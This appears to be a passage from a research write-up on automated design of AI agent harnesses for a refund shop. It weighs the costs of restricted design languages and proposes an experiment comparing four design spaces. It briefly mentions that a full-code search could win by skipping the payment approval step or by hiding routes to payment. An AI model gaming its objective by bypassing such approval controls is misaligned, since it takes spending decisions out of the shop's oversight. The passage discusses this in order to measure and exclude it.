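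### Costs that benchmark scores leave out

A shop can estimate how much extra work a lower score would create for its staff. If it handles 200 refunds a day, an agent that resolves five percentage points fewer sends ten more cases to staff, which takes 100 minutes a day at ten minutes each. This assumes that the agent hands over the cases it can't resolve. If it made a wrong payment instead, that could cost the shop much more. Permission limits can lower the score further, by more than 20 points on average in one test of CaMeL.

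**Rejected designs.** Most of the money in a search goes on running the practice tasks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, writing the changes accounted for less than 10% of the cost. If a static check rejects a fifth of proposals, the designer has to write 1.25 proposals for each one that runs, which raises the total cost by 2.5% when writing takes 10% of the budget.

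Wrongly rejecting an excellent design is more serious, because the search never scores it. The shop can estimate this loss by running a random sample of rejected designs in the practice shop. Suppose the checker rejects 300 designs and the shop tests 30 of them. If three beat the best accepted design on fresh cases, and a reviewer confirms that they keep the approval rule, the checker has probably rejected about 30 such designs. The shop should then make the check more precise.

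Suppose the shop spends two hours reviewing each of seven operators, or 14 hours in total. Reviewing the best design from each search then takes one hour as a typed graph, compared with four hours as full code. The restricted language saves review time overall from the fifth search onwards. For a single search, reading the full code would be quicker, but ruling out hidden routes to payment would be harder.

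A typed language needs upkeep. When the shop starts offering store credit, a full-code designer can use the new tool straight away, but with a typed language someone first has to add an operator, its types, its rules and the code that runs it. If each such change takes two working days and the shop makes six a year, upkeep takes 12 working days a year. The agent also has to do without each new tool until its operator is ready.

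### An experiment that varies only the design space

Cheng and colleagues say that a test of one part of a system like theirs should not change the program that runs the agents, the scoring, the division of tasks or the budget. Applied to design spaces, this principle suggests running four searches with the same designer and search method.

| Search | What the designer may write |
|---|---|
| Full code | Any Python program |
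| Restricted Python | Python that only connects approved operators |
| Typed graph | The same designs as restricted Python, in a graph notation |
| Typed graph with code | The typed graph, plus one operator that runs generated code |

Comparing full code with restricted Python measures the effect of restricting the search space. Comparing restricted Python with the typed graph measures the effect of the notation, which matters because models are trained on far more Python than any specialised graph language. The last search tests how much performance a single code operator recovers.

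All four should start from the same harness, one that every space can express. The designer should receive the same records of earlier rounds and the same instructions, apart from the description of the language. Each search should test the same number of candidates and have the same spending limit. Money spent on rejected proposals should count towards that limit, since it is part of the cost of a restriction.

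The final comparison should include only designs that follow the safety rules. Otherwise, a full-code search could win by skipping the approval step. The results should also include the number of winning designs that broke a rule.

An engineer could then try to rewrite each full-code winner as a typed graph. If the rewritten version scores equally well, the restricted space contained that design and the search missed it. If the engineer can't rewrite it that way, the lost points are evidence of a gap between $S_F^*$ and $S_R^*$. This would help separate the two bracketed terms in the formula at the start of this section.

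To test whether restrictions hold back strong designers, the experiment needs a strong and a weak designer, with the same model inside all the agents. The quantity to estimate is

$$D = (S_F - S_R)_{\text{strong designer}} - (S_F - S_R)_{\text{weak designer}}$$

A clearly positive $D$ would support the argument.

Running ten searches in each of the four spaces with each of two designers, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, makes 80 searches. With GLM-5.3-Flash inside the agents, the searches and final tests would cost roughly $7,000 to $8,000 at the prices in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. That study used 339 test tasks, and its intervals for the difference between two harnesses extended about four points either way. More searches wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because all the designs are tested on the same tasks. Using four times as many test tasks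 would roughly halve the intervals and bring the total cost to about $21,000.

A refund shop could run a smaller version with one designer and two search spaces: full code and restricted Python. It can invent as many test cases as it needs, and the full-code designs would only have to run in the practice shop.
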